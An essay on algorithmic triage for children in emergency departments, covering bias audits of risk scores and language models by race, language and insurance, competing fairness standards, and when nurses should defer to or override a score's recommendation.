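The best-known American example of a badly chosen measure comes from outside emergency care. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that used past spending to measure illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill White patients.

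The model's inputs can also be less accurate for some children than for others. Pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin, can read too high in people with dark skin. If a girl's true saturation is 91% but the screen shows 94%, the falsely reassuring number goes into the model, and the nurse and anyone who later reviews the decision see the same number.

A child with a regular doctor arrives with a list of diagnoses on record, while a child whose family has just moved may have a blank record that the model treats as good health. In their Californian study, Sax and colleagues used an index of each child's other illnesses and earlier hospital care. The SGEM's *Are ESI Levels Accurate for Triage of Pediatric Patients* (2025), from an emergency medicine podcast, questions whether busy triage nurses could look all of this up. Software can do so in a second,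 but this helps only the children who have a record.

According to AHRQ, Kaiser Permanente's developers plan to check their predictors for bias and favour the models with "the best performance and least biased predictors". But the model that performs best could easily have more biased predictors than another. For example, a child's previous admissions probably predict the next one well, partly because the same families find it easier to get a bed each time.

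### Who nurses undertriage in behavioural health

Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, studied children aged 5 to 17 who came to 15 American departments with problems such as suicidal thoughts or aggression. Of the 74,564 visits the researchers could classify, nurses overtriaged the child in 57% and undertriaged the child in 8.5%.

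The overtriage figure is probably too high. Under the Emergency Severity Index, nurses should place a child at level 2 if she is a danger to herself or others, and they gave that level in 84% of visits. The researchers' records did not show which children were a danger in this way. A physically well 15-year-old who had planned to kill herself would therefore count as overtriaged, even though the nurse followed the handbook. Undertriage is rarer but more worrying, because a suicidal child may leave before anyone has assessed her.

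After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of being undertriaged rather than correctly triaged were 1.46 times as high for Hispanic children as for White children, and 1.28 times as high for Black children. They were 1.31 times as high for children whose families preferred Spanish as for those whose families preferred English. Nurses undertriaged about 19 in 100 White children, not counting those they overtriaged. An odds ratio of 1.46 would raise that to about 26 in 100.

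The unadjusted figures look quite different. Nurses undertriaged 8.1% of Hispanic children, 8.3% of Black children and 8.5% of White children. Both sets of figures can be true if the groups use different hospitals. Suppose one hospital undertriages 5% of White children and 7% of Hispanic children, and another undertriages 10% and 12%. If 40% of the White children and 80% of the Hispanic children go to the first hospital, the overall rate is 8% for both groups, even though Hispanic children are undertriaged more often at both hospitals. This may not be what happened, but a department checking its own triage needs to compare groups among its own patients, and the adjusted figures are closer to that comparison.

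Black children also had higher odds of overtriage (odds ratio 1.17), so their triage levels were less accurate in both directions. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that staff may see Black youths as older or more aggressive than they are. Raising every Black child's triage level would make overtriage worse.

Because the study judged triage partly by later tests and treatment, it may also miss some undertriage. If staff order too few tests for Hispanic children, some who needed a more urgent level will appear to have been triaged correctly.

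Language is a more practical place to start than race. In *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine*, Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain (2025) report an unadjusted undertriage rate of 10.4% for Spanish-speaking families, compared with 8.3% for English speakers. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 1.6 times as high for families preferring Spanish as for those preferring English, and 1.5 times as high for those preferring other languages. They contrast this with earlier studies, in which Black children were at the highest risk. Hoffmann and colleagues report that emergency staff routinely underuse professional interpreters, so using them more often is part of the remedy.

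Software may also perform worse in some languages. ReachMD reports that performance fell by 12% to 18% when families described a fever in Spanish, though it doesn't say which measure fell. An audit should analyse each language separately. In Boston, doctors admitted 11.2% of children from Spanish-speaking families, 19.0% from English-speaking families and 22.7% from Arabic-speaking families, so a single "non-English" group would have hidden the twofold difference between Spanish and Arabic speakers.

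### Changing one detail about the child

Comparisons between groups of patients are hard to interpret because the groups may differ in how ill they are. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) raises this problem for comparisons by race, because unequal access to healthcare affects patients before they reach the triage desk. An identity swap avoids this by keeping the medical facts the same and changing only who the patient is said to be.

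Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open-source language models for bias in triage. They gave each model 352 well-documented visits from a paediatric emergency department (they didn't report a more exact age range) and asked for a triage level. Then they added one phrase about the child's race, language, insurance or circumstances and asked again. They instructed every model to ignore such details. They dropped one model from the bias analysis because it seldom gave the same answer twice to an unchanged case.

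The results for a small general model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after the team trained it further on triage cases, show how to read such an audit.

| Phrase added | Original model: less urgent | Original model: more urgent | Trained model: less urgent | Trained model: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

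Adding that the family spoke English changed 19% of the original model's answers, so a change from the first answer is not enough to establish bias. The useful comparison is between the answers when the family is said to speak English and when it is said to need an interpreter. The model tended to move children up the queue if an interpreter was needed, whereas nurses tend to undertriage these children. A department that welcomed this as a correction would be relying on an accident that the next version of the model could reverse.

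Neither larger size nor medical training prevented models from changing their answers when a demographic phrase was added. The further-trained small model kept its answer in 95% of cases, compared with 47% for the largest general model and 28% for one of the medical models. The small model's answers still varied with insurance status. It moved 7.7% of children to a less urgent level when they were described as privately insured, and 4.0% when they were described as uninsured.

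A model could pass this test by ignoring everything added to a case, so the researchers also added real signs of danger. The trained model moved up every child when the added phrase described a seizure, and 89% of children when it described them as lethargic and difficult to rouse.

Passing an identity swap is still weak evidence of fairness. A score that doesn't use race or language as inputs passes automatically because there is nothing to swap, yet it may do badly for children with blank records. The swap also can't detect bias in how staff wrote the notes. Suppose two toddlers have the same infection. One mother speaks English, and the nurse writes "fever, hard to wake, not drinking since morning". The other mother needs an interpreter but doesn't have one, and the nurse writes "fever". An audit would change the stated language on each note but wouldn't compare the two notes. Sparse notes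 like the second were also largely missing from the test cases, because the researchers had selected well-documented ones.

The choice of which details to vary matters too. Aljohani and colleagues did not vary the child's sex, which a separate audit, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), examines. In Boston, nurses were less likely to assign triage level 2 to girls than to boys.

### Two standards of fairness

A department also has to compare the score's results across groups, and two reasonable standards for doing this can conflict. The first requires the score to be calibrated in every group, so that 5% means the same risk for everybody. The second, which computer scientists call equal opportunity, requires the score's sensitivity to be the same in every group.

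Suppose 1,000 children from each of two groups come to a department, and the software gives each child a risk score of either 5% or 0.5%. The scores are accurate in both groups, and the cut-off for level 2 is 2%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children scored at 5% (seen now) | 200 | 100 |
| Critically ill among them | 10 | 5 |
| Children scored at 0.5% (may wait) | 800 | 900 |
| Critically ill among them | 4 | 4.5 |
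| Share of critically ill children found | 10 of 14 (71%) | 5 of 9.5 (53%) |

The figures for group B are expected numbers, so they are not all whole numbers. Children with the same risk get the same score regardless of group, yet a critically ill child in group B has a 47% chance of being sent to wait, compared with 29% in group A.

The department could close the gap by flagging more of group B. To find 71% of the critically ill children in that group, it would have to move up about 357 of the 900 who scored 0.5%. They would go ahead of 800 children in group A with the same risk, and 199 out of every 200 children moved up would not be critically ill. The department could instead flag fewer of group A, sending about 53 children with a 5% risk to the waiting room. That would miss two or three more critically ill children in group A without finding any more in group B.

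When the harm is a longer wait, I think the first standard should decide the order of the queue. Moving one child up makes another wait longer, and a parent in group A could fairly ask why a child at equal risk was seen first. Few people would be satisfied to hear that this was done to make two percentages match.

Calibration is too low a standard for judging the software. Suppose it had no information about individual children in group B and gave each of them the group's average risk, 0.95%. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the software would find none of the ill children. A gap in sensitivity is therefore a reason to check what information the score lacks about group B. These children may have blank records, or an illness that is hard to recognise early.

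The best response is usually to recheck these children while they wait. If rechecks caught two of the 4.5 ill children in group B who were sent to wait, the share of the group's ill children found would rise from 53% to 74%. The department should offer the same rechecks to group A. The gap between the groups might remain, but the department would no longer rely on the original score alone to find group B's ill children.

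Few departments could detect such a gap on their own. Distinguishing 71% from 53% reliably requires data on about 100 critically ill children in each group, which means about 11,000 visits from group B. Smaller hospitals would have to pool their results, and for rarer groups even a large network may never have enough cases.

### Children whom a score may read poorly

Infants need separate checks because their risk changes quickly with age. In Boston, doctors admitted 30% of babies under three months but only 15% of those aged six to twelve months. The youngest babies made up 4% of visits, so a model could do badly on all of them with little effect on its overall accuracy, and a single result for under-fives would hide that failure.

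In a child who can't speak, the usual signs may be missing or mean something else. A boy with a severe brain injury may always score below normal on the standard scale of consciousness. Software that uses only today's score could flag him at every visit and still miss the day when he becomes drowsier than usual. His parents would probably notice the change, which is a reason to ask them.

Researchers can also overlook such children. When Hoffmann and colleagues judged whether nurses had overtriaged a child, they treated a missing pain score as a score below 7 out of 10. If a nurse rightly placed a non-verbal girl in severe pain at level 2 but recorded no pain score, the decision could therefore count as overtriage. A model trained or tested on such judgements would be rewarded for making her wait longer.

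In the behavioural health study, nurses also undertriaged 11.3% of children with long-term complex conditions, compared with 8.1% of other children. ReachMD reports that AI models are less reliable for children with these conditions too. Rare conditions are even harder for a model because its training data contains few examples. If one child in 10,000 has a certain metabolic disorder, a training set of 100,000 visits may include about ten by children with that disorder. A few hours of vomiting can be dangerous for some of these children, but the model learns from the records of thousands of others that vomiting usually passes.

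An audit cannot produce a reliable figure for a group of ten children. A department should therefore list the conditions and disabilities for which it has no evidence that the score works, and have the software show no recommendation for children who have them. Otherwise, a low score could lead a nurse to believe there is good evidence that the child can wait.

### Whether to correct a score for race, language or deprivation

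Suppose an audit finds that, among Black children given a 3% risk of serious illness, 5% are seriously ill. A department could correct the error so that the same score means the same risk for them as for everyone else. It could also go further and give disadvantaged children priority over others with the same risk, but the case for doing so is much weaker.

A department that knows the score is too low for these children and leaves it unchanged is choosing to make them wait longer than equally ill White children. Refusing to consider race would not make the score neutral. The objection to adjusting the score by race is that race is a crude substitute for whatever causes the error. A Black child with complete records and no language barrier would get the same adjustment as one whose illness the software can hardly detect.

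The correction can also make the gap worse. If the model predicts admission, and similar Black children have 0.77 times the odds of admission, adding race as an input will lower their scores. Before correcting anything, the department must decide whether it trusts the outcome the model predicts. It should then look for the cause of the gap, such as a missing interpreter or a blank record, and adjust for race itself only if a gap remains and anti-discrimination law allows it.

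Giving disadvantaged patients priority is more controversial. *The role of social justice in triage revisited* (Holzer, Biller-Andorno and Baumann, 2024) reviews the debate about intensive care in the pandemic, which was not specifically about children. Some ethicists argued that giving beds to the patients most likely to survive would leave disadvantaged groups even further behind. They proposed bonus points for deprived patients, or a correction factor to reduce the effect of inequality on a patient's score. Vogelstein and Krishnamurthi replied that the benefit would not justify even one extra death (1,001 deaths instead of 1,000), and that the people harmed by the policy had not caused the injustice.

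Holzer and colleagues argue that saving lives comes first in an acute emergency, or in a society that is only moderately unjust, but that redressing injustice may matter more where it is deep or triage has become routine. By that reasoning, disadvantage should count for more in an ordinary emergency department than after a disaster, because children from the same neighbourhoods wait an extra half-hour every evening.

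I am not persuaded that this justifies bonus points in the queue. An earlier turn does very little to make up for poor housing or the lack of a family doctor, while the sicker child who is moved back could suffer lasting harm. A department can do more for disadvantaged families by paying for interpreters and extra nurses at the desk, without moving any child back.

A weaker form of the proposal is easier to accept. The philosopher Lynette Reid, whom Holzer and colleagues discuss, would disregard small differences in patients' chances of survival. No triage score can reliably separate a 4.8% risk from a 5.1% risk, so a department could treat children with those scores as tied. It would then usually see whoever arrived first, which favours families with cars. Seeing the poorer family first might offset that, but a nurse would have to guess each family's income and would often be wrong.

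### Whether overrides narrow the gaps

Nurses may notice what the score leaves out, but they can also bring back inequalities it would have avoided. Yale Daily News' *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines* describes a study of more than 90,000 cases of queue jumping at one American hospital between 2017 and 2020. Patients were more likely to be passed over if they were Black, Hispanic, Spanish-speaking or insured through Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes. The article does not give their ages. Hazar Khidir, one of the researchers, cautions that the cause is "not just a triage nurse being racist" and points to wider economic and structural problems.

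*Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (2026) finds differences by age, insurance and language among patients with the same triage level. An audit that checks only triage levels will miss these differences, so a department should also compare how long children wait for a doctor.

Overrides can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on which mistakes nurses catch. In the example above, the score misses four critically ill children in group A and 4.5 in group B. If nurses move up half of these children in each group, the share of critically ill children found rises to 86% in A and 76% in B, and the gap shrinks from 19 percentage points to 9. If they move up half in A but only a fifth in B, the shares are 86% and 62%, and the gap grows to 24 points. Nurses would still have found children in both groups that the score missed, so a department that looked only at its total would consider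 the overrides a success.

Nurses could easily fall into the second pattern unintentionally. They are more likely to catch a mistake if a parent can explain what has changed, which is harder without an interpreter. To detect this pattern, the department has to look back at the seriously ill children whose scores placed them low in the queue, and compare the share that nurses moved up in each group. Counting overrides is not enough, because nurses might move up equal numbers in both groups and still choose the wrong children in one.

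## Whether the clinician or the score should prevail

A nurse who disagrees with the software's recommendation has to choose a triage level within minutes, though an audit can show only months later whether she was right. Suppose a father brings in an eighteen-month-old boy who has been vomiting since the morning. The boy's vital signs are normal for his age, and the software estimates a 0.5% risk of serious illness and recommends level 4. The nurse thinks he belongs at level 2, because he lies limp against his father's shoulder and doesn't pull away when she clips the oxygen probe to his toe. He may wait for hours if she follows the software, but overriding it puts him ahead of other children.

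Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, use "disagreement" for any case in which a system's output differs from what the clinician would prefer to do. They find three proposals in the literature for how the clinician should respond: defer to the output, overrule it, or ask another human. Most of this literature is about diagnosis by doctors, who usually have more time than a triage nurse.

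### The case for following the score

The argument for deference has two premises:

- The software makes fewer mistakes than the nurse.
- The nurse should use whichever method makes fewer mistakes, because mistakes harm children.

It follows that she should put the boy at level 4. The classic evidence for the first premise comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules, and in almost all of them the rules did at least as well. Later comparisons have generally supported his finding.

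Pozzi and colleagues discuss a version of Grote and Berens's argument, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. Grote and Berens think deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice" because it has probably learned from several experts. This is a much weaker claim than saying the dermatologist has a duty to defer. Their reason applies only partly to triage, because a model that learns from many nurses can average out one nurse's lapses but will copy the mistakes that most of them make.

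The argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. If the only choices are "urgent" and "can wait", then

software's accuracy − nurse's accuracy = share of cases where only the software is right − share where only the nurse is right

Cases where the nurse and the software are both right or both wrong affect their accuracy equally. So if the software is more accurate overall, it must be right in more than half of the disagreements. A nurse who always followed her own judgement would do worse than one who always deferred to the software.

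She has a third option, however, because disagreements are not all alike. Suppose that a department looks back at 100 of them.

| Basis of the nurse's view | Disagreements | Nurse right | Software right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign for which the software has no input | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Her own reading of data the software also has | 80 | 15 | 65 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Always deferring to the score leads to 30 mistakes, and always overriding it leads to 70. Overriding it only when the nurse has seen something the software has no input for leads to 20. The error in the argument for deference is to apply an average over all disagreements to each one. The boy's limpness puts him in the top row, where the nurse is usually right.

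Pozzi and colleagues add that claims about the accuracy of medical AI are often inflated, and that deferring to it undervalues what clinicians learn from experience and from patients' own accounts. The argument for deference also assumes that the software makes fewer mistakes than clinicians, and in paediatric triage there is still no good evidence for this.

### The case for the nurse

Supporters of overruling the score argue that the nurse can see the boy, has a duty of care towards him and can explain her decision to his father. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. Software does none of these things, so a clinician can't transfer her accountability to it.

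Even if all this is true, it doesn't follow that the nurse's triage level should prevail. A doctor who uses a blood test to treat a child is responsible for the treatment, and the laboratory's analyser is not a moral agent, but nobody concludes that she should guess the child's potassium level instead. Being responsible for a decision is a reason to make it well, which may mean accepting good advice.

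A better reason to defer to the clinician is that she can see the boy, which affects who is likely to be right. But this supports her only when she sees something relevant that the software lacks. If she wants to move him up the queue because of his heart rate, which the software already has, she has no such advantage.

Official guidance rarely makes this distinction. Pozzi and colleagues quote the World Health Organization, the American Medical Association and the European Union's AI Act, all of which call for a human to be able to override an AI system. None of the quoted passages specifies when the human should do so, which means a nurse may override a score because she dislikes computers or because she has noticed that a child is limp.

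Overruling a computer can also cause harm. Pozzi and colleagues cite a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, which seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that comparable cases involving medical AI are poorly documented. Such cases may be rare, or few researchers may have looked for them.

Many people think the physician should prevail. In *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that a physician's judgement on treatment should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. The question described the algorithm as accurate but did not describe the physician, so the answers probably reflect who the students think should decide rather than who they think would be right.

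About 30% of the students agreed that the patient should choose, which for a toddler would mean a parent. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* objects to asking patients to choose between a doctor and a system when they can assess neither. The nurse should consider what the father tells her, but he can't choose the triage level, for the same reason that parents can't each set their own child's cut-off.

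### Asking another human

Kempt and Nagel (2021) argue in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* that a doctor's disagreement with software differs from a disagreement with another doctor. Two doctors can settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons, because one may point to a finding that the other overlooked. A diagnostic system may be accurate, but a doctor can't challenge its reasoning, so she must either accept a diagnosis she can't confirm or reject it without being able to explain what is wrong with it.

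One proposal is a "rule of disagreement", under which the doctor goes ahead if the system confirms her diagnosis and asks another physician if its diagnosis differs too much from hers. She still makes the final decision, but she can discuss it with a colleague who can explain their reasoning.

The rule suits the boy's case quite well, since a senior nurse could look at him in a minute or two. Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion may take time the patient doesn't have, but they are thinking of treatment for a blood clot in the lung, and a quick look at a child takes much less time. The number of disagreements matters more. Suppose a department sees 250 children a day, and the nurse and the software choose different levels for 30% of them. At three minutes each, the 75 second opinions would take almost four hours. If the department asked for a second opinion only when the nurse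 and the software disagreed about whether a child should be seen now or could wait, and this happened with 5% of children, the second opinions would take less than 40 minutes.

A second person may disagree with both the clinician and the score. If the senior nurse thinks the boy belongs at level 3, the department still needs a way to decide his level.

A more serious weakness is that the rule treats agreement as safe. In the earlier example of 20 seriously ill children, nurses alone missed seven and the software missed four. Two children were missed by both, so the rule would not prompt a second assessment of either child. Hughes's two-year-old could easily have been one of them, because the nurse had already decided that she could wait. Pozzi and colleagues borrow the term "false confirmation" for cases where an AI output makes a clinician more confident in a mistake they share. A nurse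 with doubts about the girl might have gone back to check on her, but a matching recommendation from the software could have removed those doubts.

The nurse also has to form her own view before she sees the score. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel warn that a physician might wait for the machine's diagnosis and then fit her own to it, so that no disagreement appears. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has made a diagnosis, and an appeal to physicians' ethics. The appeal is unlikely to help much on a busy evening, because a nurse can adopt the score on the screen without noticing.

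### Asking why the two differ

Pozzi and colleagues reject deference, overruling and second opinions as general rules because all three treat disagreement as a contest that one side must win. In their hypothetical case, Dr Parker is treating a 75-year-old man with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. She prefers to monitor him without drugs, but an AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The recommendation prompts her to reconsider, and she chooses a short course with a lower risk of bleeding, neither obeying the system nor dismissing it.

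Triage has no compromise equivalent to the short course. Level 3, halfway between levels 2 and 4, would suit the boy badly whether the nurse or the score was right. If he is seriously ill, he could still wait for hours, and if he could safely have waited at level 4, he would go ahead of other children for no good reason. But the nurse can compromise on what she does next by pressing his skin to see how fast the colour returns, repeating his vital signs, or asking a passing doctor to look at him. Pozzi and colleagues recommend gathering more evidence or repeating a test, which at the triage desk may settle the question in a couple of minutes.

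They also distinguish disagreements by their source, which is the most useful part of their proposal for triage. The nurse may have evidence that the software lacks, such as the boy's limpness. She may have the same evidence but weigh it differently, in which case there is more reason to follow a well-tested score, because it weighs the same few numbers consistently. Or she may have a different aim. For example, a girl with a badly burned hand may have almost no chance of needing intensive care, but the nurse may still want her seen at once because she is in agony. The nurse and the score can both be right about this girl, and a more accurate prediction of intensive care would not justify leaving her in pain.

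Pozzi and colleagues conclude that medicine shouldn't adopt a standard protocol for all disagreements, since disagreements arise from such varied sources. This is harder to accept in triage, where a nurse with a queue needs a default. Without one, the result will depend on her temperament, which is close to what Pozzi and colleagues themselves complain about in overruling.

### Whether the score is an authority or a piece of evidence

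The idea of a contest between clinician and score comes partly from the philosophical notion of an epistemic authority, a source whose judgement deserves special weight. Pozzi and colleagues use Arnon Keren's definition, under which an authority's word both adds to a person's evidence and gives her a reason to disregard other evidence she has. If the score were an authority in this sense, the nurse should disregard the boy's limpness once she has seen the recommendation.

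Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this view AI preemptionism. Its main support is the track-record argument. If a system reliably outperforms the nurse, combining her reasons with its output risks making the result less accurate than the output alone, so she would do better to replace her reasons entirely with the output.

Lange rejects this because even a reliable system's output may not reflect everything the user knows. A good record makes the problem worse, since users may assume that the output already accounts for their reasons. Software also seldom indicates uncertainty that would warn them. A clinician who sets aside her own reasons in favour of an unexplained output has no grounds for her decision that she could examine or defend.

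Lange prefers a total-evidence view, in which the output is one reason among others and does not replace the user's judgement. The user gives it considerable weight and defers by default, but she withholds or reconsiders her deference in any of these circumstances:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, as with a toddler if developers tested the software only on adults.
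- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as an audit showing that the software misses ill babies.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last of these covers the boy, and it is easier to apply in triage than in some other fields. A radiologist may not know whether an image model took account of a faint shadow, but a nurse can tell what a triage model leaves out from its list of inputs, without understanding how the model works. The list that Levin and colleagues give for their system does not include limpness.

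On the total-evidence view, a user who finds no exception should still defer to an AI system that counts as an authority. But Lange thinks few current systems are reliable enough, and monitored closely enough, to count as authorities. A triage tool without good evidence in children clearly does not meet that standard, so for now a nurse has no general duty on this view to defer to it.

Another argument is that medical AI cannot be an authority, however well it performs, because doctors' authority rests on a scientific method that looks for causes, whereas a model finds statistical associations. On this view, AI is a tool that doctors should use without submitting to it. A reply can draw on *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, where Funer and Wiesing (2024) write that since the rise of evidence-based medicine, doctors have judged treatments by whether they work, and explaining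 why has mattered less. Ordering a queue depends even less on causes, since the nurse can decide that the boy should go first without knowing what is making him ill.

Calling the score a tool also doesn't settle how far clinicians should trust it. A thermometer is a tool too, but a nurse who thinks a child feels hotter than the reading takes his temperature again rather than writing down her own estimate.

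### How much one observation should count

In his Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra objects that a total-evidence view requires the clinician to weigh the output against her own evidence but doesn't specify how. He compares it with other philosophical views on disagreement. The steadfast view allows a person to keep her opinion when an equally competent peer disagrees. The equal-weight view requires her to split the difference, so if one doctor puts the chance of a disease at 0.3 and a colleague puts it at 0.7, both should move to 0.5.

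If the nurse puts the boy's risk at 10% and the software puts it at 0.5%, the average is 5.25%. That is just above the invented department's cut-off of 5%, so he moves to level 2. But the average would be the same if she had arrived at 10% by misreading his heart rate. Giving the two estimates equal weight also assumes that the nurse and the software are peers, which is hard to establish. Mishra cites a comparison in medical imaging in which the best models detected 87% of cases and the best humans 86.4%. It is unclear whether such a small difference makes the models superior or leaves the two as equals.

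Mishra finds Bayesian updating more precise. The nurse starts from the score and adjusts it for what she alone has seen:

odds of serious illness after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that, among children who score 0.5%, 50% of those who are seriously ill are limp, as are 4% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 4, or 12.5. The boy's odds of serious illness therefore rise from 1:199 to 12.5:199, a risk of about 6%, so he belongs at level 2.

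The software's estimate of 0.5% is correct for children with the boy's recorded details, and 6% is correct for those who are also limp. The nurse does not have to believe that he is seriously ill, since there is still a 94% chance that he isn't. The decision should therefore depend on whether his risk is above the cut-off once the nurse has taken everything into account, rather than on whether the nurse or the software is more likely to be right.

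The calculation also shows why his heart rate can't justify an override in the same way. The software has already used it, so among children with the same score, a heart rate like his may be hardly more common in those who are seriously ill. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and a nurse who raises his risk because of his heart rate is counting it twice. Mishra suggests that a clinician should first compare her view with the model's using only the information they both have, and then add the rest. This is good advice but hard to follow, because a nurse who has seen a limp child can't easily judge him as if she had seen only his numbers.

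No nurse will do this arithmetic at the desk, and hospitals are unlikely to have measured the ratio for most signs among children with low scores. The calculation is more useful to a department deciding which signs should count. The department could record for a year which low-scoring children were limp, then see how many of them turned out to be seriously ill.

### Broken legs, real and imagined

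Meehl illustrated the limits of statistical prediction with what became known as the broken-leg case. A formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. It would be foolish to stand by the prediction, because this one fact outweighs everything else. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data.

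Suppose the boy's father now mentions an empty packet of heart tablets on the kitchen floor. The boy's vital signs may still be normal, and if the recorded complaint is only "vomiting", the score will not reflect the tablets. The nurse should override at once. Limpness is weaker evidence, but it doesn't have to be as conclusive as a broken leg to justify an override. If the cut-off is 5%, a fact that raises a child's risk from 0.5% to 6% is enough.

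People allowed to override a formula in exceptional cases, like Meehl's broken leg, tend to find exceptions too often and can end up doing worse than the formula. The invented department shows how this might happen. Each month the software scores 800 children at 0.5%, and four of them are seriously ill. If nurses move up only the limp children, they move about 34 and find two of the four, or one for every 17 moved. Only two seriously ill children remain among the other 766. If the nurses also move up 80 of these each month who worry them but look no different from the rest, they will find about one more seriously ill child every five months. In that time, about 400 children will have gone ahead of others without good reason.

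A nurse remembers the child she nearly sent to wait, but she might never notice the harm to another child who waited longer because of an unnecessary override.

Hunches are the difficult cases. Pozzi and colleagues value the trained "gut feeling" of experienced clinicians, and a nurse may react to a child's limpness before she can put it into words. But she may also be reacting to a bad case she saw last week. A hunch deserves weight only if similar hunches have been right often enough, and a department can check this by asking nurses to record their hunches. Until it has done so, the nurse should treat a hunch as a reason to look at the child again.

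### A right to override and a duty to override

Most guidance on human control gives clinicians a right to override, which protects their judgement from interference but which they may choose not to use. A duty to override would require them to act for the child's protection. If a nurse sees that a boy is limp and believes on good grounds that he belongs at triage level 2, but leaves him at level 4 because the system recommends it, she does more than decline to use a right. She exposes him to a risk she had reason to prevent, which is wrong even if he turns out to have a mild stomach bug.

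A nurse with a duty to override the score must also have the right to do so, because a department can't fairly blame her for following a recommendation that it forbade her to change. But that right exists for the child's sake. Funer and Wiesing make this point about doctors' professional autonomy in general, which they separate from the personal conscience that allows a doctor to refuse to take part in something like an abortion. Others should respect a patient's unreasonable choice about his own life, but a doctor has no such freedom with somebody else's treatment. Her professional autonomy deserves protection only so far as it serves patients better than the alternatives would.

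Funer and Wiesing hold that a physician may depart from an AI recommendation, and may sometimes be obliged to, if she has arguments that it isn't best for this patient. They also hold that she has no right to ignore AI support that serves the patient better. A nurse who overrides the score because she resents the software, or wants to show that her experience counts, can't appeal to her autonomy to justify it.

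Pozzi and colleagues quote two supporters of deference, Bjerring and Busch, who write that a practitioner's know-how may help to explain how she "can be excused" from following a superior system. Under a duty to override, by contrast, a nurse would need an excuse for following the recommendation despite seeing good reason not to.

### Where the duty comes from

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* describes the clinician as a fiduciary, someone entrusted to act in another person's interests. The clinician must ensure that decisions serve the patient and do not merely follow a model's forecast. The idea suits toddlers well, since they can't speak for themselves and their parents may not know about the score.

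On its own, however, this ground justifies too much in a queue. A nurse who acted only in the boy's interests would put him first whether or not he was limp, and she would have to do the same for the next child. Funer and Wiesing mostly set aside the fair use of scarce resources, but a triage nurse can't. Every decision she makes uses a doctor's time, so her duty can't be to get each child seen as early as possible.

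A better ground is that every child is entitled to the same standard, applied to everything the nurse knows. Suppose a girl in the same waiting room scores 6% because her oxygen level is low, and the software recommends level 2. The boy's risk is also about 6%, but part of the evidence is his limpness, which the software has no way to record. If the nurse leaves him at level 4, two children at equal risk will get different treatment only because the developers included one sign and not the other. The families waiting behind the boy can't reasonably object to an override that corrects this, because the same rule protects their own children.

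The nurse's duty to override is stronger because she may be the only member of staff who has seen that the boy is limp. No doctor has examined him yet, and his father may think he is just tired. If she doesn't act on what she has seen, it won't affect the decision. The argument from responsibility explains why she can't excuse herself by citing the score, though it doesn't show that her judgement is better.

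Nurses still have this duty even if the score is more accurate on average. The average covers every child in the department, and for most of them the nurse has no important fact that the software lacks. A score could outperform every nurse overall and still be a poor guide to a limp child. Nurses who followed it except in such cases would do better than the score alone, as some nurses in the American study appear to have done.

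Accuracy affects how far the duty extends. If developers added a reliable measure of limpness, the nurse would no longer have a special reason to override because of it. If a department found that its nurses' overrides did more harm than good overall, it could restrict them by Funer and Wiesing's reasoning, because the freedom to override would no longer serve its purpose. But it should look at the different kinds of override first. In the table of 100 disagreements, always overriding would lead to 70 mistakes and never overriding to 30, but allowing overrides based on signs the software lacks would be better than forbidding them all.

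One objection is that a nurse can't tell whether she has noticed something important that the score misses, since every override feels justified when she makes it. A duty to override that depended on her confidence would indeed do little to improve triage. It should depend instead on facts that someone else could check, such as whether the child is limp and whether the software has an input for limpness.

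### When the nurse should leave the recommendation alone

If the duty to override rests on treating equal risks equally, nurses must also have a duty not to override without good reason. A nurse who moves a child up the queue because his father is angry, or because she is alarmed by a heart rate the software has already counted, makes other children wait longer without good reason. This duty binds her only if the department has shown that the score works for children like the one in front of her. If it has not shown this for babies, for example, she has little reason to follow a recommendation to let a baby wait.

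Moving a child down the queue takes stronger evidence than moving one up. Suppose the software puts a girl's risk of serious illness at 20% and recommends level 2, but the nurse thinks she looks well enough for level 4. To bring her risk below the 5% cut-off, the nurse would need a reassuring sign that is almost five times as common in children who are not seriously ill as in those who are. Seeing her smile and eat half a biscuit may not be enough. Missing a serious illness is also usually more harmful than moving a child up unnecessarily.

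In many cases neither duty clearly applies. A nurse may notice that a child is a bit quieter than she would expect, but not know how much this should count or have time to find out. Reasonable nurses could choose different triage levels, and a right to override protects whichever choice they make in good faith.

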